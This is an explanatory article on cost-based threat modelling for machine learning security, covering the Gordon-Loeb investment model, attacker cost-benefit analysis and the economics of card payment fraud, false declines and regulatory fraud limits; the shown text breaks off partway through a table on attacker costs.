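# Cost-based threat modelling for machine learning security: deciding how much fraud or leakage to accept

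## Why an organisation accepts some attacks

Cost-based threat modelling is a method for deciding how well to protect a machine learning system when perfect protection is impossible or too expensive. Machine learning systems use patterns in past data to judge new cases, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent, an email is spam or a file is malware. People who make money from fraud, spam and malware try to get past these systems. An organisation can nearly always make its system harder to beat, but doing so costs money and often reduces accuracy or drives customers away. The organisation therefore estimates what an attack costs and earns the attacker, what the attack costs the organisation and what each possible defence would cost, then picks the defence that leaves it best off. Some attacks usually still succeed against that defence. An organisation's tolerance is the amount of fraud,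 misuse or leakage (information that outsiders gain through a model's outputs) it has decided to accept.

A threat model describes who might attack a system and how. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four parts that a threat model usually has in machine learning. The attacker's goal might be to get a malicious input past a detector (evasion), to copy the model, or to find out whose records are in its training data. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the training data, the algorithm and the features, which are the properties of an input that the model uses. Capabilities are what the attacker can do, such as sending inputs and reading the answers, or tampering with the training data. The strategy is the attacker's plan for using this knowledge and these capabilities. A cost-based threat model adds what the attacker spends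 on and gains from each attack, and what the attack and its countermeasures cost the defender.

It also helps to distinguish the model from the system. The model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, often a score. The system around it consists of the code that prepares the input, the fixed rules that may divert a case before it reaches the model, the logic that turns a score into a decision, and the staff who review doubtful cases. In network intrusion detection, for example, traffic that matches a known attack signature may never reach a machine learning model. An attacker has to beat the whole system, and a defender can add protection anywhere in it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of Microsoft's own attempts to break such products, advises testers to try simple techniques and attacks on the whole system first, because real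 adversaries are more likely to use them and an attack that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product.

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A false negative lets a malicious case through, and a false positive stops an honest one. A false positive that refuses an honest transaction or request outright is usually called a false decline. False declines are one source of friction, which is the burden a defence puts on honest users through delays, extra checks and refusals, plus the business lost as a result. To compare mistakes of different size and frequency, analysts use the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. For example, a 2% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $1,000.

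### The case against stopping everything

Cormac Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* argues that an older, textbook model of security cannot describe most of the internet. In that model, Alice protects a resource and Mallory tries a list of attacks until one works, so Alice is safe only if she blocks them all, and she cannot choose to tolerate some. But two billion users cannot each have a persistent attacker, because there are far fewer attackers than users. Even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one. The model also makes budgeting impossible, because if only complete protection counts, almost any single measure is worth nothing and nobody can say which of two threats deserves the money. It also fits badly with the fact that most people ignore most security precautions and escape regular harm.

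Herley grants that hardly anyone holds the strict view that a defender must block every attack. Most people soften it by saying that protection should suit the value of the asset, but he objects that this gives no basis for deciding what to neglect. He proposes instead that, for attackers who want money, the average gain from an attack, counting failures, must exceed its cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning stolen access into cash. A defender would have to block everything only if the asset were infinitely valuable or the attack were free.

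### The marginal rule

When partial protection is worth something, an organisation has to decide how much of it to buy. The usual economic rule is to add protection until the next unit costs more than the loss it prevents. Suppose an online marketplace faces 1,000 fraudulent orders a month and loses $100 on each one that goes through. The figures in this table are invented, and the cost of each defence includes friction.

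| Defence | Monthly cost of defence | Frauds that succeed | Fraud loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Simple rules | $10,000 | 400 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Rules and a model | $25,000 | 150 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Rules, a model and staff review | $45,000 | 50 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| All of these, plus identity checks on every order | $120,000 | 5 | $500 | $120,500 |

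The marketplace does best with rules and a model, even though 150 frauds a month still succeed. Adding staff review would stop 100 of them and save $10,000, but it would cost another $20,000. Identity checks on every order would stop nearly all fraud but leave the marketplace worse off than having no defence.

Under the rule, staff review is not worth buying because it costs more than the additional fraud it prevents. Averages can obscure this, since the whole package, including staff review, prevents $95,000 of fraud for $45,000. Nobody chose the tolerance of 150 frauds in advance. It follows from the costs and changes with them. If each fraud cost the marketplace $300, staff review would prevent $30,000 of loss for $20,000 and would be worth buying.

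### The Gordon-Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002) gave the rule its best-known mathematical form in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one thing to protect, such as a customer list. If the firm spends nothing extra on security, an attack on the list succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability. The potential loss, L, is the chance that anyone attacks multiplied by the damage if the attack works. The expected loss is therefore vL. If the firm spends an extra z on security, the probability that an attack succeeds falls to S(z, v), which they call the security breach probability.

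They put three conditions on S. Something invulnerable stays invulnerable. Spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at v. And each extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before it, so that the probability approaches zero without ever reaching it. The net benefit of spending z is then

[v − S(z, v)]L − z,

the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. If any spending is worthwhile, the best amount z* satisfies

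−S_z(z*, v)L = 1,

where S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. In words, the last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. A later paper on the model, *Investing in Cybersecurity*, spells out that this is the point where expected marginal benefit equals expected marginal cost.

One of the simplest functions that meet the conditions is S = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much protection a dollar buys. If v is 0.5, L is $1 million and α is 0.00002 per dollar, the expected loss with no spending is $500,000. The condition for the optimum becomes αvL/(αz + 1)² = 1, and since αvL is 10, αz + 1 must equal the square root of 10, about 3.16. The best spend is therefore about $108,000, which reduces the breach probability to about 16%. The remaining expected loss is about $158,000, so the firm's total cost is about $266,000. Spending either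 $200,000, which cuts the breach probability to 10%, or $50,000, which leaves it at 25%, would bring the total cost to $300,000.

The firm in this example spends about 22% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of functions the best spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. One family is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, with β at least 1. For this family the maximum is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1, as in this example, about 30% when β is 2, and approaches 37% as β grows.

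The other family, S = v^(αz + 1), describes assets that become extremely expensive to protect when they are very exposed. With α at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the vulnerability lies between roughly 0.1 and 0.7, because below that range the asset is already safe enough and above it the spending reduces the risk too little. Gordon and Loeb's example is the news that a firm is trying to sell one of its businesses, which can leak through so many people that watching them all would cost more than it saves.

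The 37% figure has become a popular rule of thumb, but it rests on several assumptions. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes and would not pay extra to avoid a gamble. It faces a single threat, and the loss is not catastrophic. Security spending makes an attack less likely to succeed but does not make anyone less likely to try. The first dollar already buys some protection, so the firm does not have to pay a large fixed cost before security improves. The result covers only the two families of functions, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it held for every function that meets their three conditions.

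Gordon and Loeb's bound on security spending does not always hold. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples, but these changed the model considerably. One, for instance, replaced steadily diminishing returns with an S-shaped curve on which early spending does little. Willemson looked for a counterexample that met the model's original conditions. He began with a threat that a firm can remove completely by spending an amount b. The breach probability after spending z is S = v(1 − z/b)^k until z reaches b, and zero after that. For k just above 2, the best spend can come close to 50% of the expected loss. If the expected loss and b are both $500,000, for example, the firm should spend about $250,000. Gordon and Loeb's conditions do not allow the breach probability to reach zero, so he replaced the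 end of the curve with a tail that only approaches zero, which does not change the best spend. Without the technical requirement that the second derivative of S be continuous, k can fall towards 1 and the best spend can approach 100% of the expected loss.

The reason is that with k near 1, each dollar buys almost as much protection as the one before, so if the early dollars were worth spending, nearly all of them are. The weaker claim that a firm should never spend more than its expected loss still holds. How much less it should spend depends on the shape of S, and Willemson points out that there is no reason to think any of the published families matches a real system. In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, he later found that the model's conditions lacked one on how the vulnerability remaining after spending should vary with the initial vulnerability.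 A security team can therefore use the marginal rule with confidence, but it would have to measure its own curve before quoting a percentage.

The assumption of a fixed threat is harder to accept. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also makes choices, and the defender's best spend is then generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the breach function but lets attacks arrive in bursts, as they tend to after someone discovers a new weakness. Each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, and in the paper's simulations a budget that rises and falls with the attacks does significantly better than a fixed one. The threat can also change for outside reasons. *Frontier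 AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) notes that AI tools built for ordinary work lower the cost of developing attacks. Last year's estimate of how many people will try may therefore be too low.

### From the attacker's costs to a decision

Apruzzese and colleagues start a step earlier than Gordon and Loeb, by asking whether anyone would launch the attack. They build on older advice that a designer should imagine the adversary, simulate the attack and develop a countermeasure if the impact is serious. They argue that impact alone is a poor guide, because even a devastating attack may not be worth defending against if nobody will bother to launch it.

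1. The designer weighs the attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost, which gives the likelihood. An attack with a high benefit and a low cost is very likely, and one with a low benefit and a high cost is unlikely.
2. The designer simulates the attack and estimates the damage. Likelihood and damage together give the risk.
3. The designer thinks of a countermeasure, estimates what it would cost to build, run and maintain, and sets that against the risk. A cheap defence against a high risk is worth having. An expensive defence against a low risk is not. For the two mixed cases their answer is "maybe".

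Likelihood here corresponds to the threat probability that Gordon and Loeb took as given, and risk is roughly their expected loss. The procedure uses scales from low to high instead of numbers, and half of the final grid is marked "maybe", where most of the difficult decisions will fall. Apruzzese and colleagues also borrow a slogan for the exercise, "Paying x (for the defense) to avoid paying y", with y much larger than x. This is stricter than the marginal rule, under which a defence that costs $9 and saves $10 is worth buying. A wide margin seems sensible when both figures are guesses.

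The procedure allows an organisation to leave some attacks alone. A spammer on Facebook who carefully imitates an ordinary user is hard to catch, but a single spam post earns so little that few spammers will make the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore consider it acceptable for the layer of Facebook's defences that looks for unusual activity to miss those few. They also warn against treating the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. When ransomware gets past a commercial malware detector, the customer may pay a ransom or spend weeks rebuilding its systems, while the detector's vendor loses almost nothing because its contract or insurance protects it. The customer and the vendor could therefore follow the same procedure and reach opposite decisions about the same defence.

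Published research gives a designer limited help with estimating costs. Apruzzese and colleagues read all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 27% never mention cost, 57% try to measure it, and the rest mention it without measuring anything. The share that measured cost rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in the two years after. However, a paper counted as measuring cost even if it reported only the number of queries an attack needs or the accuracy lost by adding a defence, and papers often left out human time and expertise. Only three of the attack papers that they single out put a price in actual currency on what the attacker needs. Most of the 88 papers (63%) ran their tests on images, while only 5% ran them on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% experimented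 on real machine learning systems.

Newer counts suggest that researchers still publish more about attacks than about defences. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted 1,162 papers cited in 16 surveys and found 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper, rising to 2.10 in security venues. Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions but expect a defence to hold across many models, datasets and adapting attackers. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) attributes part of this to a logical asymmetry, since an attack has to work only once while a defence has to work every time. It also blames reviewers for holding defences to this all-or-nothing standard without a realistic threat model. Zhang acknowledges that the counts are biased because companies seldom publish the defences they use. Even so, an organisation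 that estimated the likelihood of attacks directly from published ones would probably overestimate it.

In a public exchange in 2022, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why his team should prioritise adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool a model, when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detectors. He said the expensive part of cybercrime was the engineering needed to produce varied attacks with no telltale marks. Battista Biggio, a well-known researcher in the field, replied that research on adversarial examples still made attacks harder and had shown some designs to be much less secure than others.

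Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point. They consider it appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge who can break any system, and equally reasonable for companies, which pay for every security test they run, to deal with common threats first. They object to rejecting a paper merely because it assumes an attacker with less than perfect knowledge. A reviewer of their paper observed that a defence can reasonably assume attackers who can only send queries, but should not depend on attackers not knowing what the defender is doing, and they accepted this as legitimate.

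## Adding up the defender's costs: the case of card payments

Unlike the imaginary marketplace, a real organisation has to work out for itself what each defence costs and how many frauds it would stop. Businesses that handle card payments have had the most practice at this, partly because regulators in the United States and Europe make banks report their fraud losses.

In a card purchase, the issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processor that collects payments for the merchant. A network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between them and writes the rules both must follow. The merchant's side pays the issuer an interchange fee on each purchase. The issuer scores the purchase for risk, often with a machine learning model, and approves or declines it within seconds. Many online merchants also run their own model before they ask the issuer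 for the money.

### What to count

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy headphones for $100, and the headphones cost the shop $70. The real cardholder complains, and the issuer takes the $100 back from the shop. This is called a chargeback, and the shop also pays a fee for it of, say, $20. The shop is now $90 worse off than if the order had never arrived. Adding the $100 as well would count the loss twice, because the shop only received that money through the fraudulent order. If these were the last headphones in stock and the shop turned away a real buyer, it also lost $30 of profit, for a total loss of $120.

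The other costs invite similar mistakes.

| Cost | What to count | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen value | Cost of the goods or service, plus fees | Adding the sale price to the cost of the goods |
| Investigation | Staff time spent on disputes and suspicious orders | Leaving out time spent on orders that turn out to be honest |
| Defence | Software, data, staff and extra identity checks | Treating a fixed cost as if it rose with every order |
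| False declines | Profit on honest orders that the shop refuses | Counting the revenue instead of the profit |
| Lost customers | Profit on later purchases that customers now make elsewhere | Including customers who would have left anyway |

The first three costs usually appear in a company's accounts, but the last two do not, because accounts do not record sales that never happened. These last two costs also rise as the defence gets stricter, so a company that works only from its accounts will tend to buy too much protection.

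The best public accounts of issuers' costs are in the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs, and Covered Issuer and Merchant Fraud Losses*, which draws on a compulsory survey of debit card issuers with more than $10 billion in assets. In 2023 these issuers spent an average of 2.8 cents per purchase on preventing fraud and lost another 2.4 cents to it. A quarter of them spent a cent or less per purchase on prevention, and another quarter spent at least 4.3 cents. These prevention figures leave out the cost of monitoring transactions as they happen, which the survey counts as a processing cost.

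Issuers pay more to prevent fraud than they lose to it, but this does not show that they overspend. The 2.4 cents they lose per purchase is what remains after prevention, and nobody knows what the loss would be without it. The marginal rule depends on how much the last cent of spending saved, which cannot be worked out from an average. Prevention also saves money for merchants and cardholders. Together with issuers, they lost 8.6 cents per purchase, so an issuer that looked only at its own 2.4 cents would ignore most of the benefit.

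### Why the best amount of fraud is above zero

Patrick McKenzie, who writes about finance and software, made the best-known case for tolerating fraud in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero* (2022). He asks the reader to imagine being a company's new director of fraud, who must propose a target to the chief executive. A target of zero would be as silly as a marketing director's plan to spend nothing on marketing. Fraud is a business expense like rent, and the right amount depends on what the company gets in return for tolerating it.

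An online shop accepts some fraud in order to gain customers, because it has to decide within moments whether to trust somebody it has never met. Requiring customers to appear in person would work well against foreign fraud gangs, but it would also exclude every honest customer who lives too far away. Ordinary checks involve the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Asking for the billing address lets the shop compare it with the one the card issuer holds, but nearly every extra field on a checkout page causes some people to give up. Letting people buy without creating an account increases sales, but it also increases fraud because the shop has no history by which to judge them.

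*Fraud levels are a policy choice*, McKenzie's later commentary on the essay, traces the idea to Dan Davies, who wrote a book on financial fraud. Davies calls fraud an "equilibrium quantity" because an economy can neither check everything nor check nothing, and the amount of checking chosen determines the amount of fraud. McKenzie also describes an argument inside many companies about first-time buyers, who deserve the most suspicion even though whole departments exist to attract them. Long-standing customers deserve more trust, so a thief who takes over an old account is more dangerous than one who opens a new one.

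The essay contains hardly any data, but simple arithmetic supports its main claim about margins, that a seller with high margins should accept more fraud than one with low margins. Suppose a software company and a games console shop each receive 10,000 honest orders and 100 fraudulent ones a month. Every order is for $100 and every chargeback costs $20. A telephone check on new customers would stop 60 of the fraudulent orders, but 200 honest customers would abandon theirs. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of making the calls.

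| | Software company | Console shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of supplying an order | $10 | $90 |
| Profit on an honest order | $90 | $10 |
| Loss on a fraudulent order | $30 | $110 |
| Saved by stopping 60 frauds | $1,800 | $6,600 |
| Profit lost with 200 honest customers | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| Effect of the check | $16,200 worse off | $4,600 better off |

The two businesses should make opposite decisions, even though they face the same thieves and can use the same check. Making the same comparison for each order gives the score at which a shop should refuse it. In practice the gap between the two businesses is probably wider than the table suggests, because a thief can resell a console much more easily than a software subscription, so the console shop will attract more fraud. McKenzie says that such shops may hold every first order until a staff member has spoken to the buyer.

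### Why issuers tolerate fraud

A card issuer earns fees on purchases rather than a margin on the goods, so its reasons for approving them differ from a merchant's. In 2023 issuers received about 23 cents, or 47 basis points of the purchase value, on the average debit purchase subject to the federal cap on interchange fees. Their own fraud losses were about 5 basis points, so approving purchases is clearly profitable on average.

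The fee on a single purchase does not explain why an issuer would tolerate much fraud, though. According to the Federal Reserve, the average fraudulent debit purchase cost all parties $78, of which issuers bore about 28%, or $22. An issuer could refuse 90 honest purchases, lose 23 cents on each and still save money if it stopped one such fraud. It should worry more about losing the customer's later purchases. Someone who uses a debit card 30 times a month brings in about $83 a year in fees, nearly four times the issuer's loss on an average fraud. Many people carry several cards, so a customer whose card is refused can switch to a competitor's and keep using it.

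Issuers are generous to victims also because they want to keep customers. American law lets an issuer charge a credit card customer up to $50 for unauthorised purchases, but McKenzie says nearly all issuers waive this charge as a marketing decision. People use a card more freely if they believe a theft will cost them nothing.

Cooper and Zywicki (2017), in *A Chip Off the Old Block or a New Direction for Payment Card Security?*, extend this reasoning to the whole card system. They observe that people pay only to get something else, so they want payment to be quick and reliable. They count equipment costs as friction, along with delays and false declines. When the United States moved from magnetic stripes to chips in 2015, a chip card cost about $2 to make, compared with pennies for a magnetic-stripe card, and a new terminal cost a shop roughly $500 to $1,000. In their view, eliminating fraud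 altogether would cost so much that cards would lose most of their usefulness.

Cooper and Zywicki use this argument to defend American issuers' decision to adopt chips with signatures, when most of Europe had adopted chips with PINs. They say that the chip deals with counterfeit cards, then the largest category of fraud, and that a PIN would add cost to every purchase while preventing little more fraud. They also think the United States was right to adopt chips late, because the best mix of security at the till and in the network depends on how cheap and reliable a country's telecommunications are.

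Their model assumes, as a first approximation, that a card network acts like a benevolent planner, using its contracts to impose the mix of precautions that is best for everyone. Merchants disagreed, and Home Depot and Kroger were suing the networks at the time for refusing to let shops send chip purchases through PIN networks. Cooper and Zywicki attribute the lawsuits to the merchants' wish for cheaper processing.

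Later figures cast doubt on the prediction that chips would stop counterfeit fraud. In February 2026, Fumiko Hayashi of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reported on fraud with non-prepaid debit cards. She separates dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, from single-message networks, such as Star and Pulse, which traditionally relied on PINs. Between 2015 and 2021, counterfeit fraud fell only on the single-message networks. In 2023, it was still 8.0 basis points of the value of in-person purchases on dual-message networks, against 2.2 on single-message ones. Total in-person fraud was 14.2 and 5.1 basis points respectively. For debit and credit cards together, total in-person fraud was 0.7 basis points in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and 1.0 in Australia.

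This does not prove that PINs would have saved more than they cost. The networks serve different mixes of shops, some purchases on single-message networks no longer need a PIN, and Hayashi does not measure friction. But technical limits are unlikely to explain in-person fraud at 20 times the European rate. David Robertson, who publishes a trade newsletter on the card industry, offers a simpler explanation in the Nilson Report's *Payment Card Fraud Losses Approach 34 Billion* (2025): foreign criminals work in the United States because its merchants and issuers are reluctant to use the strictest defences. Whether that reluctance is efficient depends on who pays for the resulting fraud.

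### Who pays for a stolen-card purchase

In the United States, a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use depends on the type of card. Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act and limits that liability to $50. Debit cards and other electronic transfers come under Regulation E, to which McKenzie's essay mistakenly attributes the $50 limit for credit cards.

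Debit card customers have weaker protection. Regulation E limits a customer's liability for a lost or stolen card to $50 if the customer tells the bank within two business days of finding out. After that the limit rises to $500. A customer who doesn't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of the statement showing them can lose whatever the thief takes from then on. The card networks' zero-liability policies often go further than the law, but they have conditions and exceptions.

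After refunding the customer, the issuer can often charge the loss back to the acquirer under the network's rules, and the acquirer passes it on to the merchant. McKenzie describes this as a waterfall that nearly always ends with the merchant, which is broadly right for online purchases. For purchases in a shop, the issuer usually keeps the loss if the merchant followed the rules. When cards moved to chips, the rules changed to make merchants without chip terminals liable for counterfeit fraud. Cooper and Zywicki prefer this to a legal requirement because a shop that rarely sees fraud can keep its old terminal and accept the risk.

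The Federal Reserve's figures for 2023 show where the losses fell. They cover purchases but not cash withdrawals, and give each loss in basis points of the total value of purchases in the same row.

| US debit purchases, 2023 | Total | Merchants | Issuers | Cardholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cards | 17.6 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Dual-message networks | 17.9 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Single-message networks | 6.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
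| Prepaid cards | 312.6 | 4.6 | 132.1 | 175.9 |

Merchants bore half of all losses, and 65% of losses on online and telephone purchases. In 2011, issuers bore 60% of losses and merchants 38%. Much of the change came from the growth of online shopping, where the rules favour the issuer. The issuer decides whether to approve a purchase, but now bears little more than a quarter of the cost when it gets the decision wrong.

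The last column shows that cardholders bore less than 2% of losses in 2011 and 22% in 2023, despite the liability limits and the promises of zero liability. Prepaid cards account for part of this increase, because fraud on them is extremely common and their holders bear more than half of the losses. Yet cardholders also bore about 14% of losses on ordinary debit cards on dual-message networks and 21% on single-message ones. Hayashi found that on dual-message networks from 2021 to 2023, in-person fraud losses fell by 1.0 basis point for merchants and 0.2 for issuers but rose by 0.8 for cardholders. The data do not show why. An issuer that adds up only its own costs will leave out cardholders' losses.

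Merchants also pay for some of the fraud that issuers absorb. Federal rules cap the interchange fee on most debit purchases from large issuers at 21 cents plus 5 basis points of the purchase, with an extra cent for issuers that meet fraud-prevention standards. Those 5 basis points are almost exactly equal to these issuers' fraud losses in 2023. Merchants recover their costs through prices, so customers who have never been defrauded also pay a little.

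### How much fraud there is

*Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (Nilson Report, 2026) reports that issuers, merchants and processors worldwide lost $33.41 billion to card fraud in 2024. This was a small share of the $51.92 trillion spent on cards that year, equal to 6.43 cents per $100, or 6.43 basis points, down from 6.58 the year before. The United States had 26% of the spending and 42% of the losses, so its rate was roughly 10 basis points, compared with 5 for the rest of the world.

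European rates are lower. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank puts fraud on cards issued in the European Economic Area at €1.3 billion in 2024, or 3.3 basis points. Remote purchases, made over the internet or otherwise at a distance, accounted for 28% of card spending but more than 80% of card fraud.

| Payments covered | Year | Fraud rate (basis points) | Source |
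|---|---|---|---|
| All cards, worldwide | 2024 | 6.4 | Nilson Report |
| Cards issued in the European Economic Area | 2024 | 3.3 | EBA and ECB |
| The same, remote purchases | 2024 | 9.1 | EBA and ECB |
| The same, in-person purchases | 2024 | 0.7 | EBA and ECB |
| Debit and prepaid cards from large US issuers | 2023 | 17.6 | Federal Reserve |
| US debit cards in person, dual-message networks | 2023 | 14.2 | Kansas City Fed |
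| US debit cards in person, single-message networks | 2023 | 5.1 | Kansas City Fed |

These rates measure slightly different things. The Nilson Report leaves out losses that fall on cardholders, while the Federal Reserve includes them. The European figure is the total value of fraudulent payments, regardless of who bears the loss or whether anyone recovers the money. Before comparing itself with others, a company should check that its own rate uses the same numerator and denominator. An online shop with a fraud rate of 9 basis points is well above the average for European cards but close to the average for remote purchases.

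European cardholders are not fully protected either. They bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, and the share ranged from 12% in some countries to more than 87% in others. The EBA and ECB suggest that national authorities may disagree about when a customer has authorised a payment or been grossly negligent. (For bank transfers the customer's share was about 85%, largely because many victims had been tricked into sending the money themselves.)

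Averages can also hide fraud that has moved from one channel to another. The Federal Reserve notes that chips pushed fraud from shops towards remote purchases. An issuer that counted the fall in shop fraud without subtracting the rise in remote fraud would overstate what its chips had saved.

### False declines

None of these statistics includes the honest purchases that merchants and issuers refused. The Federal Reserve's survey counts only settled purchases and expressly excludes denials. Card fraud rates are therefore published to a hundredth of a basis point, but there is no official figure for honest purchases refused, which are one of the main costs of preventing fraud.

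Industry surveys have produced very large estimates of false declines. The best known comes from the consultancy Javelin Strategy & Research, which estimated in 2015 that American issuers wrongly declined $118 billion of purchases a year, compared with about $9 billion of actual card fraud. Companies that sell fraud detection software have repeated the comparison ever since, usually to suggest that false declines cost 13 times as much as fraud.

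The numbers do not support that conclusion. A survey of cardholders relies on people to remember their declined purchases and to know why the issuer declined them, when the cause may have been a low balance or a mistyped number. The comparison is also between the full price of the declined purchases and actual fraud losses. Many people whose card is declined pay another way, and the merchant then loses nothing. Suppose shoppers completed four-fifths of those purchases with another card and merchants would have earned a 30% margin on the rest. The lost profit would be about $7 billion, less than the fraud losses. Different assumptions would give a very different answer, and we can't tell from the survey which ones are right.

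Better evidence comes from inside individual banks. In 2018 Roy Wedge and colleagues at MIT tested a new fraud model on 1.85 million card transactions from a large multinational bank. The model used more than 200 features describing each card's past behaviour, and it produced 54% fewer false positives than the bank's existing system. They put the saving at €190,000, or about 10 cents per transaction. They measured the reduction in false positives, but the saving also depends on the cost they assumed for each one. The experiment shows that the bank was refusing or questioning many honest customers unnecessarily, but not how many of them left.

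A company can learn more about its own customers from its own orders than from surveys. It can approve a small random sample of the orders it would normally refuse, and use the share that never leads to a chargeback to estimate its false declines. It can then estimate what refusals cost by following refused customers for a year and comparing their spending with that of similar customers whose orders it approved. The test lets through some extra fraud, and those losses are part of the cost of finding out whether the defence is worthwhile.

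### Rules that put a number on tolerance

Regulators and card networks seldom let companies decide entirely for themselves how much fraud to accept. The clearest example is EU law, which generally requires strong customer authentication for electronic payments. Customers must prove their identity in two independent ways, for instance with a password and a code sent to their phone. This works quite well for cards. In the European Economic Area in 2024, card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. But the extra step interrupts the purchase, so the rules allow exemptions.

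One exemption is for remote payments that a provider's risk analysis finds to be low-risk. A provider may use it only if its own fraud rate is low enough, and the limit gets stricter as the payment gets larger. The technical standards that the European Commission adopted in November 2017 set these reference rates for cards:

| Largest payment that can skip strong authentication | Highest fraud rate allowed | Expected loss on that payment at that rate |
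|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €0.13 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €0.15 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €0.05 |

The last column multiplies the other two. The limits appear to allow a loss of about 13 to 15 cents on payments at the top of the two lower bands, and a much smaller loss above €250. A provider whose fraud rate equalled the European average for remote card payments, 0.091%, could skip authentication only on payments up to €100. To reach the next band, it would have to cut fraud by about a third. The rule thus rewards better fraud detection by letting providers skip authentication on larger payments. A provider that skips authentication is also liable for unauthorised payments, so it bears the cost of its own choice.

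The EBA and ECB's December 2025 report still describes the exemption and its €500 ceiling, although the EU has been preparing to replace the payments directive that the standards are based on. Providers used the exemption for 29% of the remote card payments that skipped strong authentication in 2024. The fraud rate on those payments was between 0.08% and 0.09%, close to the average for all remote card payments. That is a little disappointing for payments a model had judged safe, though payments without authentication would normally have a higher fraud rate than average. The EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters target payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

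Card networks also set limits. Each month Visa adds up a merchant's fraud reports and disputes on remote payments and divides the total by the merchant's number of settled payments. Under Visa's schedule published in 2025, a merchant in the United States, Canada or Europe counts as excessive from April 2026 if this ratio reaches 1.5%, down from 2.2%, and the merchant has at least 1,500 reports and disputes in the month. Visa can then charge the acquirer, which will usually pass the cost on or drop the merchant.

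Unlike the fraud rates in the tables above, this ratio counts cases instead of money, includes disputes about matters such as faulty goods, and can count one theft twice if it produces both a fraud report and a dispute. It matters a great deal to sellers with high margins. The software company in the earlier example earns $90 on an honest order and loses $30 on a fraudulent one, so if Visa did not intervene, it could profitably accept a fraud rate many times higher than 1.5%. Visa has reason to intervene because each fraud also takes up the issuer's time and makes a cardholder more nervous about using the card.

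Britain recently moved in the opposite direction. On 19 March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, removed the fixed £100 cap on contactless card payments and let firms set their own limits. The cap had crudely limited losses, since a thief with a stolen card could spend no more than £100 at a time without the PIN. Members of the public objected, worried that thieves could steal more and that people would spend too freely.

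The case for the change is that contactless fraud is rare and that issuers, which normally have to refund it, have good reason to choose sensible limits. European data support the first point, with a fraud rate below 0.01% in 2024 on contactless payments that skipped strong authentication. But those payments were also capped, which is one reason the rate was so low. An issuer estimating the cost of a £200 limit cannot simply apply the old rate to larger payments, because a higher limit makes a stolen card more valuable to a thief.

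## Estimating what an attack costs the attacker

The number of people who attempt a fraud depends on how much they expect to earn and spend. A higher contactless limit lets a thief earn more from a stolen card, while a better detector makes attackers spend more. An organisation can find most of its own costs in its accounts or by experiment, but attackers do not publish theirs, so it has to estimate them item by item.

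### When an attack pays

| Attacker's cost | What it covers | How a defender can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Running attack software or paying for an AI model's output | Make each attempt need more work |
| Queries | Trial inputs that show how the system responds | Limit trials and hide risk scores |
| Accounts | New, bought or hijacked accounts to act from | Check new accounts more carefully |
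| Stolen credentials | Card numbers, passwords and access tokens | Cancel them sooner |
| Skilled time | Finding a weakness, building tools, talking to victims | Change the system so that old work stops being useful |
| Getting caught | Lost accounts, frozen money, prosecution | Detect and report attacks faster |

Apruzzese and colleagues describe the purpose of security as raising this bill, either by making attackers use more resources or by making failure worse for them. Herley's condition, that the expected gain must exceed the expected cost, can be written for each attempt as

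pG > c + F/N.

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and G is what the attacker keeps from a success after paying whoever helps turn it into cash. On the right, c is what the attacker spends on each attempt, including the expected loss from getting caught. F is the one-off cost of preparing the attack, such as writing a tool, and N is the number of attempts the attacker can make before the defender stops the attack.

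The difference between F and c matters a great deal. For example, if a fraud succeeds once in 100 attempts and earns $200 per success, its expected gain before costs is $2 per attempt. One gang might spend $10,000 on a tool and then 10 cents per attempt, while another works by hand at $3 per attempt with no preparation.

| Attempts | Victims | Cost per victim with the tool | Cost per victim by hand |
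|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $1,010 | $300 |
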